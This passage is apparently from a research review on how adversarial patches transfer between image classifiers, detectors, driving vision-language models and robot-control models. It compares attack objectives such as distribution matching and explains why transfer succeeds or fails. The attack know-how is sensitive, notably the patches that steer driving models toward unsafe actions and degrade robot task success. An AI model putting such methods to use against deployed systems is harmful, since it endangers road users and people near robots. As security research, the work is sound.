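These figures leave out success on the source model, so a low rate could also mean that the search for a patch failed. This is unlikely for Swin, because Dutta and Zhang ran Brown and colleagues' method directly on two Swin models, with patches of similar size, and reached success rates of 97.9% and 99.8%. There is no such check for ConvNeXt.

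### Matching the features of a whole class

Brown and colleagues' method maximises the target's probability on the source model. Labarbarie and colleagues instead try to give attacked pictures the same features as real pictures of the target class. Let $h_1,\dots,h_n$ be the feature vectors of $n$ attacked pictures just before the class scores, and $g_1,\dots,g_n$ those of $n$ real pictures of the target class. With equal numbers of pictures, the patch minimises

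$$W=\min_{\pi}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|h_i-g_{\pi(i)}\big\|^2$$

where $\pi$ runs over every way of pairing attacked pictures with real ones. This is the squared Wasserstein distance, which comes from optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. A penalty on fine detail keeps the patch printable.

A one-dimensional example shows why the pairing matters. Suppose three attacked pictures have features 0, 1 and 2, and three pictures of the target class have features 5, 6 and 7. A patch that adds 5 to every feature brings the distance to zero. If the target were a single picture with feature 6, the same shift would leave an average squared distance of 0.67. The attack would then keep pushing all three pictures toward one point, which is hard for a universal patch because it changes different pictures in much the same way.

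Inkawhich and colleagues' attack aims at a single picture, and its results depend heavily on which picture is used. For patches made on the smallest Swin model with "Australian terrier" as the target class, three different pictures gave average transfer rates of 0.1%, 1.7% and 8.3%. Matching the whole class instead gave 16.1%.

The next table shows the results of distribution matching for all six groups.

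| Source of the patch | Older convolutional | Newer ResNet-50s | EfficientNet | ConvNeXt | DeiT | Swin | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older convolutional | 39.7% | 13.0% | 8.3% | 2.4% | 4.9% | 3.2% | 11.9% |
| Newer ResNet-50s | 19.0% | 11.4% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 4.2% | 7.8% |
| EfficientNet | 35.1% | 10.5% | 32.0% | 2.3% | 7.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| ConvNeXt | 3.5% | 12.2% | 0.9% | 25.1% | 2.0% | 15.1% | 9.8% |
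| DeiT | 22.3% | 11.4% | 10.2% | 5.3% | 39.5% | 9.3% | 16.3% |
| Swin | 20.6% | 17.9% | 8.1% | 17.7% | 13.6% | 49.1% | 21.1% |

A faster version of the method projects the vectors onto 500 random directions. Along each direction, the best pairing matches the vectors in sorted order. This version raised the mean for Swin patches to 22.6%, compared with 15.5% for the best source under Brown and colleagues' method.

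The new objective's benefit depends on which network the patch was computed on. It hardly changed the success of patches from older convolutional networks on ConvNeXt, DeiT or Swin, but it raised the success of ConvNeXt patches within the group from 1.0% to 25.1%. Computing a patch on four older networks at once did not significantly improve transfer to ConvNeXt or Swin.

The choice of layer also matters. With the faster version on Swin, matching features only at the end of the second of four stages gave 0.2%, compared with 0.1% for clean pictures, while matching them at the last layer gave 21.6%. Early features apparently contain too little information about the class, although aiming at a middle layer sometimes helps with noise.

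Distribution matching kept its advantage when the patches were printed. In videos of printed patches beside a banana, a cup and a keyboard, its two versions produced the target class in 23.4% and 29.3% of cases. Aiming at a single picture did so in 9.3% of cases, and every other method in less than 2%.

### Adversarially trained models as victims and sources

Labarbarie and colleagues also tested two networks adversarially trained against noise, a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-Small. Patches from Swin lowered their accuracy from 65.4% to 57.7% but produced the target class only 0.7% of the time. Pintor and colleagues found the same pattern with a different set of patches. These patches therefore appear to transfer if any misclassification counts as success (the untargeted rate), but not if only the target class counts (the targeted rate).

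By contrast, when the source network was also adversarially trained, patches made on one of the two networks produced the target class on the other in 39.0% of cases. One network is convolutional and the other is a transformer, yet the patches transferred between them about as well as ordinary patches transfer between older convolutional networks.

Brown and colleagues' method did equally well here, at 39.2%. Its patches from adversarially trained sources also reached 43.1% on the older convolutional networks, more than patches from those networks themselves. Success remained low on ConvNeXt (3.4%) and Swin (5.2%), but the mean over the six ordinary groups was 16.7%, slightly above the mean for the best ordinary source. Adversarially training the source also helps noise transfer, which suggests that some of the properties that make a good source are common to both attacks.

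### More evidence from classifiers

Pintor and colleagues computed their patches on three networks at once and tested them on 127 ImageNet models. On ordinary networks outside the original three, the target class often did not rank first but did enter the top five or ten. A patch with a low targeted success rate can therefore still add evidence for the target, but not enough to overcome the other classes.

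The amount of evidence required also depends on the picture. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) reports that when these patches were retested together with ordinary, non-adversarial noise, their success rate on SqueezeNet rose from 58% to over 75%. SqueezeNet was one of the three source models, so this is not transfer, but it suggests that the same patch succeeds more often when something else weakens the evidence for the correct class. For the same reason, a victim model that recognises clean pictures by a wide margin should be harder to fool.

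Most of the other recent evidence on classifiers comes from narrower tasks or easier attack goals:

- **Nearly invisible patches.** Dutta and Zhang tested transfer only for untargeted attacks. Success depended on how similar the two architectures were and on their relative sizes. Their black-box success rates of 89% to 97% are not transfer rates, because the attack could query the victim up to 12,000 times.
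- **Traffic signs.** *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports transfer of up to 74.0% for patches along the edges of signs, but limited success on one network with a different design. The test used only pictures on which the attack had already fooled the source, which tends to raise the rate.
- **Convolutional networks to transformers.** *Vision Transformers* (2025), a paper on realistic-looking patches, reports success from 40.04% to over 99% on four transformers. It links the lower rates to larger and more varied pretraining data.

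The 40% to 99% range is far above the 4.0% that Brown and colleagues' method achieved on DeiT, but the results may reflect different goals. In the published example, the patch lowers the probability of the original prediction from 99.35% to 30.28%, which is much easier than making one chosen class out of 1,000 rank first.

In *CAAP*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the shape of the patch, which most patch research leaves fixed. They attacked palmprint recognition networks, which identify a person from a picture of the palm. They computed each universal patch on six networks and tested it on a seventh, counting any wrong identity as a success. One patch was a square of 729 pixels and the other a cross of about 700, so both covered just over 4% of the picture.

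| Victim not used to make the patch | Square | Cross |
|---|---|---|
| CCNet (built for palmprints) | 8.0% | 79.3% |
| CompNet (built for palmprints) | 61.0% | 98.7% |
| CO3Net (built for palmprints) | 72.5% | 96.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 83.5% | 85.3% |
| VGG-16 | 99.2% | 89.5% |

The cross's advantage may come from reaching more of the long lines that these networks use. But on two of three image datasets, it also did much better when Liu and colleagues computed the patch directly on CCNet (79.5% compared with 31.7% on one of them). Much of the difference may therefore come from the strength of the attack rather than its ability to transfer.

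### Detectors, driving models and robots

The systems in this part are not classifiers, and their success rates cannot be compared with those above. They are useful mainly for showing how transfer depends on the task and on the earlier models a system was built from.

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, tried to hide people from eight object detectors. They set average precision without a patch to 100%. Patches made using one detector and tested on another reduced it to between 0.1% and 44.3%. Hiding a person is an easier goal than producing a chosen class.

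For segmentation models, which label every pixel of a street scene, *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that patches are of practical use only against their own source model. The task probably contributes to this poor transfer, since a patch has to change the labels of many pixels it does not cover.

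In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) put patches on simulated bus shelters and billboards to attack three driving models that describe the scene and recommend an action. Patches transferred from one model to another led to the attacker's chosen unsafe action in 58% to 74% of frames. The researchers emphasise transfer rates of 73% to 91%, but these are the transferred attack's success rate divided by the success rate of an attack without transfer. One of them divides by the victim model's rate, although their formula calls for the source model's. The 58% to 74% figures also include any unsafe recommendations the models would have made without a patch, and the models have only a few actions to choose from.

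*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, by Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), shows that such a baseline matters. They attacked robot-control models through the public vision-language models that developers had built them from. The table shows how often the robot model OpenVLA completed its tasks.

| Patch in the camera's view | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 68.8% |
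| Random pixels | 49.0% |
| Made on OpenVLA's ancestor, Prismatic | 33.2% |
| Made on LLaVA, which shares the language model but not the vision encoder | 43.8% |
| Made on PaliGemma, a more distant model | 48.7% |

Random pixels did more than half as much damage as the best patch. The PaliGemma patch did no more harm than random pixels, but without that comparison it would appear to transfer well. The difference between Prismatic and LLaVA suggests that sharing a vision encoder matters more than sharing a language model. Patches may also fail to transfer to a descendant of the model they were made on. Those made on PaliGemma barely affected its descendant $\pi_{0.5}$, whose training had changed much of the original model and whose actions come from a separate component that refines them in several steps.

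### Overfitting to one decision boundary

Labarbarie and colleagues argue that methods like the one from Brown and colleagues fit the patch to the source model's boundary between classes. They tested this by keeping the smallest Swin model's encoder, which is everything before the last layer, and training a new last layer from scratch to compute the class scores. The new classifier was as accurate as the old one.

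| Method | Change in targeted success with the new last layer |
|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | −61.4% |
| Karmon and colleagues | −42.6% |
| Distribution matching, exact version | −5.6% |
| Distribution matching, faster version | −0.3% |

The patch changes the features in the same way under both classifiers, so the loss must come from the last layer. This is the most direct evidence for any of the explanations.

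Patches probably transfer differently because ordinary pictures do not fully determine a classifier's weights. Suppose features have two dimensions, and the second is zero for every ordinary picture. Two classifiers whose last layers give the target class the weights (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) would then score every ordinary picture the same. A patch that adds (0, 4) to the features raises the target's score by 2 in the first classifier and lowers it by 2 in the second. A patch that adds (2, 0) raises both scores by 2. An attack that matches the features of real pictures tends to produce the second kind of patch. Real features vary at least slightly in every direction, so the difference between the two kinds is one of degree.

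Overfitting to the last layer cannot explain all the lost transfer. If Brown and colleagues' patches started near the 99.8% that Dutta and Zhang measured on the same model, about 39% would remain after the last layer changed, but the average on other Swin models was 6.2%. Most of the remaining loss would then come from differences between the encoders.

Transfer depends on the source model as well as the objective. On adversarially trained sources, Brown and colleagues' method transferred as well as distribution matching, so maximising a class probability does not always lead to overfitting. The two methods were also almost equal on the older convolutional networks. If the overfitting explanation is right, replacing the last layer of a ResNet-18 or an adversarially trained ResNet-50 should weaken Brown and colleagues' patches much less than it did on Swin.

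### How the model combines positions

A patch might depend on how the source model combines information from different parts of an image. On a convolutional network with average pooling, it can change the prediction by producing a few feature vectors large enough to dominate the average. On a vision transformer, it can do so by drawing attention to its own tokens, and an image-specific patch may depend on its exact alignment with the token grid. These methods may not work on a model that combines positions differently.

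The distribution-matching results suggest that this is not the main obstacle. If it were, patches should transfer well among transformers and among convolutional networks but poorly between the two kinds. Yet DeiT patches succeeded on 22.3% of pictures for the older convolutional networks and only 9.3% for Swin, another transformer. ConvNeXt is convolutional, but its patches did much better on Swin (15.1%) than on the older convolutional networks (3.5%). The 39% transfer between an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and DeiT is even stronger evidence that patches can transfer between the two kinds.

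The token grid is also an unlikely cause here, because these patches had to work at random positions, angles and sizes, so they could not depend on one alignment with the grid. The grid could still prevent transfer for patches fitted to a single position.

A patch's position affects which models are vulnerable to it. Labarbarie and colleagues tested 40-pixel patches in different positions and averaged the results of four methods. Moving the patch from a corner to the centre lowered accuracy from 71.1% to 61.5% for the older convolutional networks, but only from 82.0% to 80.7% for ConvNeXt. A model that gives extra weight to the centre is more vulnerable to a patch placed there, whichever model was used to make the patch.

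None of these tests examined the victim model's internal computations. A direct test would measure its feature norms and attention weights when a transferred patch fails. If the patch still produced long vectors or captured attention, but the model didn't predict the target class, then the way the model combines positions would not be what prevented the transfer. It could also help to train two transformers that differ only in whether they classify from the class token or from the average of all tokens, and then exchange patches between them.

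### The weaker signal of universal patterns

Park and colleagues found that universal noise transferred less well than image-specific noise. Most of the patches above are universal, so they may also transfer less well than image-specific patches would. Like universal noise, a universal patch can't rely on weak patterns that help only in particular pictures.

This is an extrapolation for patches, because none of the transfer studies above compares universal and image-specific patches made with the same method and tested on the same models. Dutta and Zhang made image-specific patches, but they measured only untargeted transfer, and their patches also had to be nearly invisible.

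Universal patches can transfer well. The universal Swin patches reached 49.1% on other Swin models and averaged 15.6% on the five other groups. Every patch in the two large tables is universal, so universality may lower all of the rates together, but it cannot explain the differences within either table.

The missing experiment is to compute patches for 1, 10 and 1,000 pictures while holding area, pixel limits, target class and source model fixed. If making one patch work on many pictures hurts transfer, then transfer should fall as the number of pictures grows, even among patches that do equally well on the source model. Transfer could also rise, because a patch that has to work on many pictures has less freedom to exploit peculiarities of the source model.

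### Visible content that models share

Universal patches often resemble their target class, and any accurate classifier should respond to features of that class. If this explains why patches transfer, the recognisable part of a patch transfers to other classifiers and the rest works only on the source model.

Pasted real objects produced the target class in 1.4% of cases, compared with 0.1% for clean pictures, so models share a small response to ordinary content. Patches from the older networks were about 13 times as effective as the real object within their own group, and more than four times as effective on ConvNeXt. Something other than a normal picture of the object therefore transfers, perhaps an exaggerated version of its colours and textures.

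The groups ranked in nearly the same order by their response to real objects as by their response to patches from the older networks. We would expect this if content transfers, but also if some models are more sensitive to anything conspicuous. Six groups are too few to tell these possibilities apart.

Restricting what a patch can look like seems to make transfer worse. Casper and colleagues' method makes patches with an image generator, which limits them to fairly realistic images. When Labarbarie and colleagues ran it on the older networks, its average success on the other five groups was about 6% of its success within that group, compared with 13% for Brown and colleagues' method. But the generator limits the attack in many ways besides how closely a patch can resemble its target.

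None of these studies measured resemblance and transfer together. Researchers could ask people to rate how much each patch looks like its target, or they could reward or penalise resemblance when optimising patches while keeping success on the source model constant. If patches without recognisable target features transferred equally well, visible content would not explain the transfer.

### Training recipes

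The newer ResNet-50s are the best evidence that training matters. They have the same basic design as one of the older networks, but patches from the older group succeeded against them on only 9.6% of pictures, compared with 36.6% within that group. Labarbarie and colleagues suggest that newer training methods, which distort and blend pictures, make models less sensitive to conspicuous patches. One such method, CutMix, combines pictures and divides the label according to the area each one covers. A network trained this way is taught to give a square covering 10% of the picture only about 10% of the probability.

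The comparison is confounded because one of the two newer models was also trained on unlabelled pictures. Newer recipes also don't always give protection. Gu and colleagues found that adding a normalisation technique during training made a ResNet-18 more vulnerable to patches computed directly on it.

Newer models still respond to small regions, but usually not to patches from older networks. Patches computed directly on Swin succeed almost every time, and some transfer well to ConvNeXt. These results fit better with the idea that newer recipes change which local patterns a model uses than with the idea that newer models ignore local regions. Patches from older models would then contain the wrong patterns.

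That version would also explain some of the source-model results. Strong CutMix training made networks poor sources of transferable noise, and Brown and colleagues' patches from Swin and ConvNeXt also transferred badly. Distribution matching recovered much of that transfer without retraining the models, so the useful patterns were present in the source models, but optimizing the older objective had not found them.

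To test the effect of training recipes, researchers would have to train one architecture with several recipes, compute patches directly on each version, and try those patches on the other versions. If patches work equally well on the versions they were computed on but transfer depends on the recipe, the models use different local patterns. If patches also have to be larger to work on versions trained with newer recipes, those versions are less sensitive to small regions. If the recipe affects neither direct attacks nor transfer, the gap between older and newer models must come from their design.

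### Patches and noise on equal terms

None of these studies tests patches and noise on the same source models, victims, target classes and success criterion. Published figures therefore do not show which kind of attack transfers better in general, and even a rough comparison gives different answers for different methods:

| Attack from convolutional networks with ordinary training | Average targeted success on ConvNeXt and two kinds of transformer |
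|---|---|
| PGD noise, 16/255 | 0.0% |
| Brown and colleagues' patch | 3.2% |
| Distribution-matching patch | 3.5% |
| OPS noise, 16/255 | 11.7% |

The noise figures come from Wang, Zheng and colleagues, who used one ResNet-50 as the source and ran each attack for only 10 steps. The patch figures are averages over several older source networks, and the two sets of figures use different victim networks and target classes. Each noise pattern was made for a single picture and did not have to work when moved, while each patch had to work on any picture and at many positions. The patches transfer better than the basic noise attack but worse than the specialised one, so the choice of noise attack alone can reverse the ranking.

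Area alone may matter less than this comparison suggests. Ozbulak and colleagues confined noise to part of the picture, and most of their successful attacks still transferred. But they counted any wrong class as a success and restricted the pixel values, so their result does not settle how a targeted patch of the same size would transfer.

A matched test would compute image-specific and universal versions of both attacks on the same sources, with equal search effort. It would count only pictures that every victim labels correctly before the attack, and report success on the source alongside success on each victim. It would also include random noise, random patches and pasted real objects, to show how much of each success rate comes from damage to the image or from ordinary content. For each kind of attack, it would need both an ordinary method and a transfer-oriented one, such as PGD and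 OPS for noise, and Brown and colleagues' method and distribution matching for patches.
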